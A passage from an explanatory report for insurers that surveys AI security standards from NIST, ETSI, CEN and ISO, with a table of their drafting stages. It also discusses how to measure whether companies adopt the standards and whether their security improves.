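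NIST has two projects that adapt its general security documents to AI. The Cyber AI Profile shows how to apply the Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The control overlays are closer to a checklist. They select controls from NIST's large catalogue and adjust them for a particular use, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running a single agent.

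| Document | Stage and date | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | European Standard, December 2025 | Checklist for an assessment or contract |
| TR 104 128 | Technical report, May 2025 | Examples of how to meet the provisions |
| TS 104 216 | In development, January 2026 | Method of assessment, once published |
| prEN 18282 | Draft for public enquiry, May 2026 | Preparation for Article 15 if a system is high-risk |
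| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft international standard, cited in May 2026 | Shared definitions and threat guidance |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Adding AI to an existing security programme |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Choosing controls for one type of system |

Before the insurer cites any of the drafts in a contract, it should check for a newer edition and specify the exact version in the contract. Otherwise, a change to the draft could change the supplier's obligations.

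### Formal adoption and actual use

National standards bodies had to publish or endorse EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards by the same date. Slovenia's and Estonia's early adoption therefore shows that the European system worked as usual, but not how many companies in either country follow the standard. techUK reports that the UK government also plans to bring its code into line with ETSI's text, which would make the rules more consistent but wouldn't show how many companies follow them.

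Evidence that companies use the standard would include the number of independent assessments and of contracts that name it. Evidence that it improves security is harder to collect, because researchers would have to compare companies that follow the standard with similar companies that don't. The first results could be misleading, because a company that starts logging what its assistant does will discover attacks it used to miss, so its reported incidents may rise even as its security improves. Comparing wrongful payments and confirmed data leaks would be fairer, though companies that don't keep logs will undercount those too.
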